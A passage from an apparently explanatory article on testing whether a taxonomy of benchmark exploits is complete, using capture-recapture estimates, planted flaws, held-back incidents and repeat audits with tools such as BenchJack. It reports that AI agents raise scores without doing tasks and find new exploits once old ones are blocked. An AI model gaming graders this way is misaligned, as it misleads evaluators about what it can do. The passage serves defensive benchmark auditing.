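| The sorters merge the two categories that have one incident each | 0% | 7 |

The last row is more worrying because merging two rare categories makes the taxonomy appear complete, although nobody has learned anything new about benchmarks. The sorters should agree on how finely to divide incidents before they see the estimate, and two groups should sort the incidents separately.

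### Why the estimates are usually too low

Auditors tend to find the easy flaws, so their lists overlap too much and the formula underestimates the total. If a benchmark has 20 easy flaws that each auditor has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones that each has a 20% chance of finding, two auditors would each find about 22 flaws and share about 17. The formula gives 22 × 22 / 17, or about 28, when the true number is 40. The Terminal-Bench list shows signs of this pattern. The audit exactly matched 9 of the 10 instruction issues but only 5 of the 11 issues with graders and environments.

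The BixBench results show that auditors from different companies are not necessarily independent either. But some differences between models do help. GPT-5.4 made seven findings about judging models tied to one way of solving a task, and the other four models made none. A team without GPT-5.4 would have found no sign of that kind of flaw, though nobody has confirmed all seven findings.

The formula can instead overestimate the number of flaws when auditors look for different things. If two lists of 20 flaws share one entry, it gives an estimate of 400. Comparing BenchJack's findings with Auto Benchmark Audit's could produce a similar overestimate, because BenchJack looks for ways to cheat and Auto Benchmark Audit looks for obstacles to honest work. Capture-recapture makes sense only when both auditors could have found the same flaws.

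Guided audits can make the Good-Turing estimate misleadingly low. If BenchJack files every finding under one of eight classes, and each class has at least two findings, then *f*₁ is zero and so is the estimated chance of a ninth class, however many kinds of flaw the scan missed. The estimate requires freely sorted incidents, so it can't be applied to the 219 findings.

Published incidents are not a random sample either. Wang and colleagues observe that agents tend towards the easiest path to a high score, so the easiest exploits show up first. Once a benchmark team blocks those, agents look for others. In the repair experiments, they replaced blocked exploits with new ones. The frequency of past incidents can therefore understate the chance of a new exploit, especially after repairs or the release of a more capable model.

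Those experiments also provide some support for the taxonomy. Blocking the old exploits revealed many missed flaws, but the existing eight classes can describe all the new exploits. The search still used BenchJack, so it was not independent of those classes.

### A protocol for testing a taxonomy

An evaluator can test a taxonomy without relying on any one of these estimates. A practical procedure has six steps:

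1. State the purpose and scope. For V1 to V8, an incident counts only if an agent raised its score without doing the task.
2. Collect incidents and merge duplicates with the one-fix test. News reports and papers often describe the same incident, and counting it twice would hide a rare category.
3. Hold some incidents back while building the categories. The most recent ones are best, because the taxonomy has to work for future incidents.
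4. Ask at least two people to sort the held-back incidents separately. Give them an "other" category and let them mark incidents that fit more than one class.
5. Plant known flaws in a copy of a benchmark and run an audit. The auditor must not know what or where they are.
6. Repair the benchmark and audit it again, with at least one auditor who has not seen the categories.

The held-back incidents test completeness for known cases. Even if all 20 fit, the taxonomy could still fail to cover up to 14% of incidents, at 95% confidence, assuming the 20 were a random sample. It would take 59 incidents, with none marked "other", to bring that limit below 5%. Incidents marked "other" are more informative than their percentage because they show what a new category would have to describe, so a taxonomy paper should include them. Many incidents with two labels would suggest that the taxonomy needs separate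 dimensions.

An evaluator can test a taxonomy's completeness in use by planting flaws in a benchmark and counting how many an audit based on the taxonomy finds. Suppose the audit finds 15 of 20 planted flaws, along with 30 genuine ones. Its recall on the planted flaws is 75%, so if it finds genuine flaws at the same rate, the benchmark has about 30 / 0.75 = 40 of them. With only 20 planted flaws, the recall could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%, which gives a range of 33 to 59 genuine flaws. Planting more flaws would narrow the range.

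The planted flaws must also be as hard to find as genuine ones. If the people who wrote the taxonomy also write the flaws, they will probably produce clear examples of their own categories, and the audit will find a larger share of them than it would of genuine flaws. Someone who has not read the taxonomy should write at least some of the flaws, basing them on real incidents from other benchmarks. A few should fit no category, to test whether auditors report problems they have no label for.

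The audits are cheap and can be quick. Tu and colleagues' five models examined 50 tasks in under 12 minutes. Human review takes longer, particularly for findings that only one model reports. Chao1 and the jackknife depend most on these findings, so a false alarm among them can raise the estimate considerably. Reviewers should check them before anyone estimates the total.

For the second audit, BenchJack has a shorter mode that writes and verifies an exploit without a separate scan. An evaluator could remove any mention of the eight classes from its prompts, let it search, and ask people to sort the exploits into those classes afterwards. Even an agent without the list may know common exploits from its training data, so a human security tester would be a useful addition. If the new auditor finds a flaw that fits no category, the taxonomy needs a new category, and earlier audits need to be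 checked for the same flaw. If the flaw fits an existing category, the checklist may still need a more specific question.
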